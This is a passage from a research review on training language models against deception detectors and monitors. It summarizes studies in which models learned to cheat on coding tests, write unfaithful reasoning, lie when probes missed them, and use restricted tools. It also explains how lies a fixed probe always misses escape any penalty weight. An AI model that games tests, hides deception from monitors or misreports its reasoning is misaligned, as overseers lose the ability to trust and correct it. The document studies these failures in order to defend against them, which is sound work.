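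Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems whose tests had known weaknesses. Two were Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two were GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. They described the weaknesses in the instructions and told the model not to exploit them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests, whether it solved the problem or cheated, and 1 point for reasoning in the required format. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and set β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

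All four models learned to cheat at most values of β. In further runs on the larger Olmo model, with β = 0.1 added, cheating appeared sooner and more consistently at lower values. The KL penalty delayed cheating but usually did not prevent it. Mroueh's formula suggests why, since at β = 0.02 the log-odds of passing the tests rise by at least 100 at the optimum. That is enough for a model to pass almost every time even if the reference model passes only once in a billion attempts. Even at β = 0.1 the increase is at least 20. If the model cannot solve a problem, it can pass the tests only by cheating.

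The KL penalty also came with less faithful reasoning. These models write out their reasoning before the code, and the researchers called it unfaithful if it did not match the output, for example if the model reasoned about an honest solution and then cheated. This measure differs from the deceptive outputs discussed so far, although unfaithful reasoning would mislead someone who relied on it to understand the code. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with β = 0 and one with β = 0.02, had similar rates of cheating, but unfaithful reasoning was substantially more common with the KL penalty. The instructions in both runs emphasized that reasoning must be faithful. Because there were so few runs, Golechha and colleagues did not claim that the penalty was the cause.

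The same team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the comparison in *Preliminary investigation* (2026), using problems that the model solved honestly less than 2% of the time. The team changed only the KL penalty between runs, and another language model judged whether the reasoning was faithful.

| Model and training | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, with and without KL (β = 0.02) | 3 random seeds | Reasoning consistently less faithful with KL |
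| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion parameters, without KL | 1 seed | About 70% unfaithful |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion parameters, with KL | 1 seed | About 100% unfaithful |

The models learned to cheat with or without the penalty. At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2% to 3% of the total training loss, so even a small term can come with a large change in what the model writes. When the team applied the KL penalty to the code but not the reasoning, unfaithfulness fell by about half. When it kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, the reasoning became faithful, but the model kept cheating.

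On separate tests of misaligned behavior, the models that cheated with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of those that cheated with unfaithful reasoning. A developer who drops the KL penalty to keep the reasoning readable might therefore get a model that behaves worse elsewhere.

The Olmo result held across three seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the setting is narrow, since the same three cheats worked on every problem, and the Qwen comparison used only one seed. There is also evidence that KL regularization can help. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which a strong enough KL term, or a strong enough penalty, stopped a model from learning to hide deception from a probe used directly in training. A developer who relies on the KL penalty for honesty therefore has to test whether β is large enough for the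 task and check the model's reasoning separately from its answers.

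## What happened when the detection rate was varied in training?

In the most direct test of how a detector's accuracy affects lying, Cundy and Gleave trained a language model repeatedly, varying only the share of lies that the detector caught. With GRPO, the trained model lied in 93% of its answers when the detector caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when it caught 95%. Honesty had the higher expected reward at both detection rates, so the expected-penalty condition predicts an honest model in both cases. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

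### Data, detector and labels

The dataset, DolusChat, holds about 65,000 invented conversations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each one gives an AI assistant a role and several facts, followed by a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, the assistant is an educational app whose log shows that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer has heard rumors and asks whether anything unusual happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and adds that use of the app rose by 12% that month.

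Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to build a lie detector, another 5% for testing, and the remaining 58,500 for training. The detector is a probe on the middle layer of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applied at the end of each answer. It gives a random prepared lie a higher score than a random prepared truth 99.3% of the time.

The probe affects the reinforcement learning only through the labels, which show the answer judged better in each pair. The labels imitate those of a company with two kinds of labeler. Cheap labelers can't recognize a lie and tend to prefer it to the truth, while experts recognize lies and usually reject them. The experts see only the answers that the probe flags. Cundy and Gleave call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD.

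No people did the labeling. A formula gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and then picked the preferred answer at random, with this probability of picking the lie:

exp(score of the lie) / [exp(score of the lie) + exp(score of the truth)]

In the preference labels, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12%. Cundy and Gleave's paper gives 5% for a detected lie, but the stated scores imply 12%, as Hollinsworth and colleagues also report. The truth wins more often than not once the detection rate exceeds 38%, or 34% if the 5% figure is right.

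The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on the preferred answers to produce the reference model, then continued training with either DPO or GRPO. GRPO requires a score for every new answer, so they first used the labels to train a reward model, a version of the same Llama model that predicts how well an answer will do. During GRPO training, the model wrote eight answers to each question, about 150,000 in all. After training, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers were deceptive.

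### GRPO switched abruptly and DPO did not

Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models closely, using the same 100 test questions for each.

| Training method | Detection rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With 100 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about three or four points, much smaller than the difference between the two GRPO models. Before this training, Llama lied in about 22% of its answers. Training with the better detector therefore probably made it more honest, and training with the weaker one made it lie about four times as often as before.

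Across the full set of GRPO runs, the deception rate stayed low while the detector caught more than 90% of lies, rose steeply as the detection rate fell, and exceeded 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75%. The exact threshold is uncertain. The paper's main text gives it as 70% in one place and 75% in another, and an appendix says that models trained with the same reward model became honest above about 60%. The plots group detection rates into five-point bins, and some settings have only two training runs, so the data aren't precise enough to place the threshold within a few points.

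With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave compare this with a hypothetical model that lies exactly as often as lies are preferred in the labels. With the 12% figure, that model's deception rate would rise in a straight line from 12% with a perfect detector to 73% with none. At a detection rate of 82%, it would be 23%, compared with the 15% measured for DPO. The DPO models therefore seem to have learned roughly how often lies are preferred, without learning which ones.

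Both methods learned from the same labels, so the large difference between them comes from the training method. However, Cundy and Gleave note that on-policy methods usually perform better, so a developer who switches to DPO for honesty may get a weaker model. Their data can't measure this loss in performance because the labels reward only the truth or a successful lie.

### Varying the KL penalty

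All the results so far used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.1. Cundy and Gleave also varied β at detection rates of about 68% and 91%.

At the 68% detection rate, about 90% of the model's answers were lies that the detector missed when the KL penalty weight, β, was below 0.05. The deception rate fell as β increased, as the theory predicts for a reference model that is mostly honest. At the 91% detection rate, changing β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the better detector left too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn to favor them, so there was little pressure toward lying for the KL penalty to counteract.

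With DPO, β made no clear difference to how often the models lied. At a detection rate of about 90%, they lied in fewer than 10% of answers even when β was extremely low.

Judging by these results, the KL penalty is most useful to a developer using GRPO when the detector is mediocre. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers training reasoning models use ever lower values of β, the weight on this penalty, so that protection may be hard to get in practice. A low β also made the answers worse, as they became repetitive at 0.001 but were varied and fluent at 0.1.

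### Why lying persisted above the break-even detection rate

With these scores, a prepared lie averages 2 − 3q and the truth averages 1, so they break even at a detection rate of one third. GRPO produced a model that lied in 93% of answers at a detection rate of 57%, where a prepared lie averages only 0.29. Cundy and Gleave derive the same formula in an appendix and state that it applies to a model that cannot fool the detector.

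The detection rate in their experiments never went clearly below one third. The main text gives the lowest rate they could reach as 35%, while an appendix gives it as 50% to 60%. Almost all the lying they observed therefore happened at rates where the simple calculation favors honesty.

The random labels explain only a small part of the gap, since they raise the break-even point from 33% to 38%. The KL penalty lowers the break-even point, which widens the gap. If the reference model lies 22% of the time and β is 0.1, the formula for the S-shaped curve gives a midpoint at a detection rate of about 29%, because a mostly honest reference model makes lying easier to stop.

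The more important problem is that q is the detection rate on prepared lies, while a GRPO-trained model writes its own. The detector missed nearly all of the trained models' lies at the setting used in training. If a model can choose among lies, lying earns more reward on average than honesty when the detector flags fewer than a third of the model's own lies, regardless of how many prepared lies it flags. This explains why lying can persist when q is above 33%, but it leaves open why a model that can find lies the detector misses became honest at 95%.

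Cundy and Gleave offer two compatible explanations. One is that GRPO gives feedback on the model's own answers, so it can reinforce whichever lies score highly, while DPO trains on only one prewritten lie per question. The comparison between the methods supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as GRPO's use of a separate reward model.

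The other explanation is that the reward model makes mistakes. GRPO uses the reward model's estimate for each new answer, not the detector's output, and the reward model can learn to favor undetected lies only if its training data contain enough of them. Of the 58,500 lies in that data, about 25,000 go undetected at a detection rate of 57% and about 2,900 at 95%.

To test this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact scores of 2, 1 and −1 instead of the noisy preferences. This gave it much better information about which lies the detector had missed. If reward-model errors were helping to keep the policy honest, lying should persist at higher detection rates with a more accurate reward model. As predicted, the policy switched to honesty at a detection rate of about 75% with the improved reward model, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one, according to the same appendix.

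The improved reward model still recognized fewer undetected lies as they became rarer:

| Detection rate | Undetected lies that the reward model recognized |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 70% |
| 70% | about 55% |
| 88% | about 35% |
| near 100% | almost none |

These figures give a rough estimate of where the switch should come. Suppose the reward model scores an undetected lie 2 when it classifies the lie correctly and −1 when it misclassifies it as detected. If r is the share classified correctly, an undetected lie scores 3r − 1 on average, which exceeds the score of 1 for the truth only when r is above two thirds. Interpolating in the table puts this below a detection rate of about 62%. This estimate is much closer to the observed 75% than the original 33%. It should still be too low, because GRPO can favor the particular lies that the reward model scores highly, while the estimate assumes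 an average undetected lie.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's errors are the whole explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognized rose by a little over half, while the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to about 90%. But a moderate improvement in the reward model could still explain that jump, because near a break-even point, a small change in reward can switch a model from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

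The larger study by Hollinsworth and colleagues also provides evidence that the reward model plays a role. They measured how reliably each reward model scored undetected lies above honest answers. This preference weakened as the detection rate rose, and policies trained with reward models that had a stronger preference told more undetected lies. The correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 across models in the Llama family and from 0.73 to 0.94 in Alibaba's Qwen family. Correlations across training runs can't prove the mechanism, but together with the reward-model swap they make it fairly convincing. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore also need a better detector to keep the policy honest.

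### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave's GRPO experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear effect of model size. The effect is also hard to predict from theory, because a larger model gives the probe clearer internal signals but also makes a better reward model, which can learn the labelers' preference for undetected lies from fewer examples.

Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment with five Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They again used DolusChat, with the same scores and a variant of GRPO. At a detection rate of 99%, the share of the Llama models' answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% to 14% as model size increased. When trained with detection rates of 90% or more, the larger models told undetected lies less often than the reference model.

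The decline with model size is well supported for Llama at detection rates of 80% and above, because it remained statistically significant when the largest model was excluded. That check is important because the 14% figure comes from a single training run, while the other main results average three. The evidence is weaker at lower detection rates. For Qwen, the decline was clear at 90% and 99% but not significant at 70% or below. Larger models were therefore easier to keep honest when the detector was good, but there is little reason to expect size to compensate for a poor detector.

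The 34% and 14% figures are based on a different detector setting from the one used in training. To compare all runs on the same scale, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if the probe gave it a lie probability below 99.9%. In the earlier study, the probe caught only about 80% of prepared lies at that strict cutoff. The training setting might therefore have flagged some of the lies counted in the 34% and 14%.

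The new curve of deception against detection rate was also less steep. At a detection rate of about 70%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in 57.5% of answers when the GPT-4o judge used the earlier study's instructions, whereas Cundy and Gleave had reported more than 85% in that region. With new instructions that counted more misleading omissions as lies, the figure was 74%. A person reviewed the 33 answers on which the two versions disagreed and agreed with the new version on 28 of them. Changing the judge's instructions can therefore change a measured deception rate by more than 15 points, though under both versions lying became rarer as the detector improved.

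Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely causes of the gentler curve are their adjustable KL penalty and shorter reward model training, with two passes through the data instead of four. They changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. When they fixed the KL coefficient in a separate set of runs, undetected deception hardly changed, so the KL penalty alone is a less likely explanation. Shorter reward model training would fit the earlier finding that lying stays advantageous for longer with better reward models.

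In further runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced the prepared answers with ones the models had generated themselves. A detector trained on the same kind of text again led to widespread lying when it missed more than a third of lies. The 8-billion-parameter model lied in 84% of test answers at a detection rate of 64%, and the 70-billion-parameter model lied in 78% at a rate of 60%.

### Training without expert labelers

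A detector helps here by directing experts to the answers most likely to be lies. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and that a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of truthful answers. In Cundy and Gleave's calculation, building the detector and reviewing everything it flags takes 18,000 expert labels. If the experts labeled randomly chosen answers instead, the same number of labels would cover 15% of all answers, and a lie would still earn about 1.5 points on average, which is more than the truth earns. With the detector, a lie earns an average of −0.4. This advantage holds only if the model doesn't learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

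Because even 18,000 expert labels are expensive, Cundy and Gleave tried a variant, SOLiD-Defer, that automatically gives every flagged answer a score of −1, whether or not it is a lie. It needs experts only to build the detector. With the original data and a detector that catches 80% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, this saves 48,600 expert labels. In their first experiments, SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as the original method up to a detection rate of 90%. At 95%, one of the trained models lied much more often, and Cundy and Gleave suspected that the reward model was learning about the detector from the growing number of false alarms.

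Hollinsworth and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in deception from removing the experts. In their runs, the two methods gave similar results, with undetected deception of roughly 10% to 20% at detection rates of 90% and above. The methods may still differ, particularly at lower detection rates, where SOLiD-Defer's results varied more from run to run.

SOLiD-Defer can tolerate many false alarms because of how it scores answers. A false alarm lowers a truthful answer's score from 1 to −1, so truthful answers average 1 − 2f, where f is the false alarm rate. Lies still average 2 − 3q, where q is the detection rate. If the detector catches 99% of lies but also flags half of all truthful answers, lies average −0.97 and truthful answers average 0. This gap is about half of what it would be without false alarms, but it is still large.

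Hollinsworth and colleagues tested almost exactly this case, using a detector built from other data that flagged about half of truthful answers. SOLiD-Defer still produced about as much undetected deception as the version with experts. But in a shorter summary of the work, they warn that the two methods match only while false positives are rare. The full paper's experiment is better evidence about deception than this warning, but they didn't measure whether penalizing so many truthful answers made them less useful.

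### Moving the detector to other data

A developer may have no examples of known lies for the task and may have to build the detector from other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried building detectors from MASK, a set of about 1,000 prompts that pressure a model to deceive, and from TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements, half of them false. They then applied these detectors to DolusChat.

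The detectors could still catch 90% of lies, but only by flagging far more truthful answers. When every flag carries a penalty, deterrence depends on q − f, shown in the last column.

| Model family | Detector built from | Truthful answers flagged (f) | q − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 0.86 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 0.76 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 0.88 |
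| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 0.23 to 0.47 |

The change of data is manageable for Llama. In the worst case for Qwen, a flat penalty on every flagged answer would have to be almost four times as large to deter the same lie. SOLiD avoids penalizing truthful answers by sending them to experts, who then have far more to read. With the study's roughly 55,000 training conversations, experts would review about 1,000 truthful answers at a false-positive rate of 1.9% and about 37,000 at a rate of 67%.

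Undetected deception after training was about the same with the transferred detectors as with the original one. But the transferred detectors require more expert labor or cause the training program to wrongly penalize truthful answers more often, and a developer who tracked only undetected deception would miss this.

The same problem can arise when the questions don't change but a different model writes the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a detector from DolusChat's answers, which come from other companies' models, and applied it to text by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At high detection rates, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Building it from the Llama model's own answers largely fixed this.

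The measured detection rate also depends on how researchers obtain the example lies. Most of the lies in the models' own text came from prompts that told the model to deceive, and the detector recognized these almost perfectly. But 271 of the 2,979 test lies for the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 for the 70-billion-parameter model came without such an instruction, and the detector flagged only 9% and 2% of these, respectively. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Still, a detection rate measured mainly on instructed lies may be a poor guide to how often the detector catches lies that a model tells on its own.

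### What the experiments leave out

Both studies used only DolusChat for training. Cundy and Gleave expect detector accuracy, exploration and KL regularization to matter on other data too, but expect the exact detection rate at which GRPO produces deceptive models to vary. The difference between their curve and the later study's suggests that this rate varies even on the same data. Developers therefore can't rely on 75%, or any other single detection rate, to make training safe.

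The simulated labelers are also much simpler than real ones. They choose based only on whether an answer is true and whether the detector flagged it, and every pair contains one lie and one truth. Real preference data often compare two honest answers, or two answers with different mistakes. Every undetected lie in the experiments also gains one point over the truth. Gains on real tasks vary, which could smooth the curve.

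Neither study measured how useful an answer was. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that this removes the main reason to use cheap labelers, which is that they can tell a helpful honest answer from an unhelpful one. A model could earn the full score for honesty with an accurate but useless reply. The researchers also varied only the detection rate and kept the scores, including the penalty weight, fixed. Their results therefore don't show whether a heavier penalty would have made up for a detector that caught only 57% of lies.

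## Why can a heavier penalty fail to stop the lying?

A heavier penalty lowers the reward only for lies that the detector flags. Real detectors catch some lies nearly always and others almost never, although the expected-penalty condition gives every lie the same detection rate, q. Training can therefore move a model from lies that are usually caught to lies that are usually missed. Cundy and Gleave point out that their method leaves this incentive in place, because the best policy is still to lie whenever the detector misses the lie and the cheap labelers prefer it. Calculations below without a named source are original.

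### Each lie has its own detection rate

Write q(y) for the chance that the detector flags a particular lie y. Suppose for now that the developer checks every output, that the detector never flags an honest answer, and that all lies gain the same G. Lie y then earns more than honesty when G is greater than λq(y), or

q(y) < G / λ

One lie below this threshold is enough to make lying earn more reward than honesty, as long as the model has a realistic chance of producing that lie during training. The average detection rate is not part of the condition.

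Suppose that G = 1 and that the detector always flags 95% of the possible lies and never flags the other 5%. The average detection rate is 0.95, which suggests a break-even weight of about 1.05. At λ = 10, a lie that the detector flags earns 9 less than honesty, but a lie that it misses still earns 1 more, as it would at λ = 1,000.

Raising the penalty weight lowers the detection rate needed to deter a lie. An increase from λ = 2 to λ = 10 lowers that rate from 50% to 10%, so it also deters lies with detection rates between those values. A further increase to λ = 100 deters only the additional lies with rates between 1% and 10%. No finite weight deters a lie that the detector never flags.

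Lies that a probe always misses are probably common, because a probe is a fixed formula that gives the same text the same score every time. A probe with an 80% detection rate misses a fifth of the lies in a test set, and it will miss those same lies each time. A heavier penalty could offset a one-in-five chance of each lie escaping, but it is never applied to lies that the probe always misses.

With false alarms and partial coverage, the line becomes f + G/(λc), which never drops below f.

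A high average detection rate can hide lies that the detector rarely catches, such as the spontaneous lies in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector flagged only 9% of these lies, but they were so few that its average would still be about 92% if it caught all the instructed ones. At G = 1 and with no false alarms, the break-even weight is 1.1 based on that average, but about 11 for the spontaneous lies alone. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the two weights are 1.04 and 50. Even these larger weights are based on averages, and some of the spontaneous lies may have a detection rate of zero.

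Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each lie with the truthful answer to the same question. The detector scored the spontaneous lie higher than the truthful answer in 53% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model and the detector's training data. Chance would be 50%. The detector scored the instructed lie higher in 90% or more of pairs.

Detection also varies widely between situations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from the model Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. A standard probe's AUC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.984 on one set to 0.374 on another, in which prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than lies, so a penalty based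 on it could encourage lying.

The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each set in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. A developer who knows in advance what kind of lie to expect can therefore do better with a specialized probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and found that the type of lie affected detection but that no ranking of the three held across datasets, so there is no single difficult type for developers to concentrate on.

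In *Telling FIBS* (2026), models hid that they had relied on an answer key. One probe flagged between 53% and 97% of these lies in most of the larger models, with false-positive rates of up to 7%. At the worst of these rates (53% and 7%) and a gain of 1 from lying, a penalty weight of about 2.2 would deter every lie if each had a 53% chance of being flagged, but no weight would be enough if the probe always missed the same 47% of lies. A developer can't tell which is true from the detection rate alone.

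### How soon training finds a missed lie

An undetected lie affects training only if the model produces it. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is an undetected lie and that each training step uses 512 answers. The chance that a step includes at least one such lie is 1 − 0.999^512, or 0.40. Over ten steps, the chance is 0.994. If the lie is 100 times rarer, reaching the same probability takes 1,000 steps.

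*SimHack* (2026) uses the same idea to predict when models will start cheating during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, its simulator draws a set of answers from the model's current mix of behaviors, then updates the mix.

With GRPO, a single sample can start reinforcing the lie. Suppose a group of eight answers has seven honest ones with a reward of 0 and one lie, missed by the detector, with a reward of 1. The lie's advantage is then +2.65, and each honest answer's is −0.38. The penalty weight doesn't affect these advantages, because the detector flagged nothing. The size of the gain doesn't matter either, since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and a lie that gained only 0.1 would have the same advantage. One update makes the lie only slightly more likely to appear again, but each later appearance that the detector misses has the same effect.

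A heavier penalty can still help indirectly. The model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so penalizing the lies the detector catches may also make the lies it would miss rarer before training has sampled any. This could explain the result cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues in which a strong enough penalty stopped a model from learning to hide deception from a probe. The effect depends on the missed lies being similar to the flagged ones, and it offers less protection once the model has found an undetected lie that earns more reward. Training on a fixed set of answers, as DPO does, avoids most of this search for undetected lies.

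Training also gives the model no incentive to make a lie harder to detect than it must be to avoid the penalty. Cundy and Gleave trained a GRPO model at a detection rate of 57%, and the detector still scored many of its undetected lies far above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught many of these lies but would also have raised more false alarms. After training, a developer can therefore look for evasion by using a stricter threshold or a separate detector that was not used in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend such additional monitoring.

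### The KL price of a rare lie

The KL penalty can outweigh the reward from a rare lie even after the model has found it. If the reference model gives an answer with probability p, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference model, so its penalty is β ln(1/p). For a lie that the reference model tells once in 1,000 answers, the penalty is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 1.38 at β = 0.2. If the lie adds 1 to the reward, always telling it is worthwhile at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.2.

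The formula for the log-odds of lying gives the exact rates. Assume that the other 999 answers in 1,000 are honest.

| KL coefficient (β) | Cost of always telling the lie | Lying rate of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 0.7% |

At β = 0.2, the KL penalty keeps the lie from dominating the model's outputs, but the model still produces it about 130 times as often as the reference model does. These rates are the same for every λ because the detector never flags this lie.

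*SAGE* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind. If only a rare set of answers earns any reward, the optimal policy's probability for any group of answers differs from the reference model's by at most (exp(R/β) − 1)p, where R is the largest reward and p is the rare set's probability under the reference model. In the example, the limit is about 0.15 at β = 0.2, close to the actual change. At β = 0.1 the limit is 22, which places no restriction on the change because a probability can't change by more than 1.

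*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target, rather than keeping β fixed. This limits how common a rare lie can become, however much reward it gains. With a target of 0.15, measured over whole answers, a lie that starts in one answer in 1,000 can't rise above about 5% of answers. The limit gives much less protection when lying is already common, as in one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparisons, where the reference model lied in 39% or 47% of its answers, depending on the judge's instructions.

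There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the KL penalty would restrain a much more capable system. The reference model usually only predicts how trusted people would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL limit cannot be relied on to control an advanced agent when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Intuitively, a lie that a trusted person would never tell would carry an infinite penalty if the reference model matched that person exactly. A model that is unsure what the person would do gives the lie some probability, which makes the penalty finite. Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found some evidence for it when they fine-tuned a language model.

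### A game between an agent, a monitor and a verifier

If an agent learns in training to tell lies that a fixed detector misses, one possible remedy is to keep training the detector. Li and colleagues analyze this remedy as a game. The agent, a language model, carries out a task and gets a reward from an evaluator who sees only part of what it did. A second language model, the monitor, reads the full record and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. A third, the verifier, scores the monitor's report. With the paper's scoring constant set to 1, a correct accusation scores 1, a correct report of no deception scores 0, and any mistake, including a missed lie, scores −1.

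The monitor tries to maximize this score, V. The agent tries to maximize

evaluator's reward − λV

An equilibrium of the game is a pair of policies in which the monitor writes the highest-scoring report for every possible record, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if the game is finite.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which every equilibrium is honest. It assumes a perfect verifier and at least one honest policy that does as well on the true task as any other. The average penalty for each dishonest policy must then exceed its advantage from deception:

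λ × average verified score > evaluation error for the dishonest policy − evaluation error for the honest policy

The evaluation error is the reward the evaluator gives minus the reward the full record deserves. The proof compares the honest policy, which incurs no penalty, with the dishonest policy, which does no better on the true task. Only evaluation error can therefore give the dishonest policy a higher reward before the penalty, and the penalty is larger than that advantage. The theorem is close to the expected-penalty condition with full coverage and perfect detection, but it requires the inequality to hold for every dishonest policy. It avoids the problem with average detection rates by assuming that the monitor and verifier miss nothing.

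The second theorem allows the verifier to make mistakes. Let ε be the largest difference between its expected score and the correct score, over all possible records and reports. The monitor still learns to report accurately if ε is below 0.5. Under correct scoring, an accurate report scores at least 1 point more than an inaccurate one. Errors can reduce that lead by at most 2ε, which is less than 1, so the accurate report still scores higher on average.

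Verifier errors also weaken the penalty. If a dishonest policy differs from the honest one only by producing deceptive records more often, the penalty weight that guarantees honesty can rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the verifier's error rate. This factor is 1.25 at ε = 0.1 and 5 at ε = 0.4.

In actual training, Li and colleagues penalize the agent only when the verifier's score is positive. Without this change, a missed lie would score −1 and the agent would receive a bonus of λ, so a heavier penalty would increase the reward for evasion. With it, the agent keeps what it gained from a missed lie but gets no bonus.

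They then give a rule for choosing the penalty weight, λ. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 is enough, because a lie can't gain more than 1 in task reward. If rewards have no upper limit, they adjust λ automatically.

The rule assumes that every lie receives the full penalty. If the system catches only a share q of some kind of lie, λ has to exceed 1/q to offset a gain of 1. In one set of experiments, the monitor caught 76%, 79% or 91% of deception, depending on which model served as verifier. Even if every lie were equally likely to be caught, these rates would raise the minimum weight to between 1.10 and 1.32. The verifier also gives only half the full score when an accusation is well supported but imprecise. A lie that always received the half score would need a weight above 2.

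### Fixed and updated monitors in training

Li and colleagues tested the method with three models, Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on three tasks. The first is a role-play in which a private work log describes something the agent did wrong, often deliberately, and a user who doesn't know about it asks why things went badly. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions using a search tool. It can also use a lookup tool that returns the correct answer, but the instructions reserve that tool for internal staff. In WebShop, the agent shops for products and has two similarly restricted tools. A reward model scores the role-play, while the rewards for SearchQA and WebShop depend only on the final answer or purchase.

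Li and colleagues count any use of a restricted tool as deception, even if the agent admits it, a broader definition than the one used here. For the role-play, another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 93.3% of 480 samples.

The table compares the untrained models with models trained in four ways. The verdict monitor is a frozen model that estimates the probability that the agent deceived. The fixed critique monitor and the updated monitor both write accusations for the verifier to check, but only the updated monitor learns during training. The role-play figures are deception rates, the SearchQA figures are the share of questions on which the agent used the restricted lookup, and the WebShop figures are restricted tool calls per shopping task.

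| Task and model | Untrained | Task reward only | Fixed verdict monitor | Fixed critique monitor | Updated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Role-play, Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| Role-play, Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 80.1% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| SearchQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
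| SearchQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| WebShop, Gemma-3-4B | 5.17 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-4B | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

According to the paper's text, training on the task reward alone drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks. Its table supports this for SearchQA, but in the role-play, deception fell in two of the three models, including Qwen3-8B, where it dropped from 69.0% to 30.9%. After training, Qwen3-8B admitted what it had done in 87% of its answers, up from 31%, so the reward model doesn't seem to have favored concealment in this case. In much of the remaining deception, the model made a harmful motive sound innocent.

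Training with a penalty based on a fixed monitor left the same model far more deceptive than training with no penalty, with deception rates of 80.1% for the verdict monitor and 96.6% for the critique monitor. These monitors may have caused this by penalizing admissions of wrongdoing more than denials. The false-positive rate would then be higher than the detection rate, and a heavier penalty would encourage lying. The published results don't test this explanation. A badly chosen weight is a less likely cause, since Li and colleagues tuned the penalty strength separately for each method.

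Under the fixed verdict monitor, deception in the role-play fell at first and then rose sharply. Use of the restricted lookup in SearchQA followed the same pattern. A developer who had stopped training at the low point would have concluded that the penalty worked. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed monitor catches straightforward deception, but the agent keeps trying other outputs. Once one deceptive output escapes the penalty, training reinforces it until it dominates. The exploration calculation predicts the same sequence. The KL penalty could have done little to prevent it, because the KL coefficients were between 0.001 and 0.01. On a reward scale of 0 to 1, the KL penalty for making a one-in-1,000 answer dominant would be at most 0.07.

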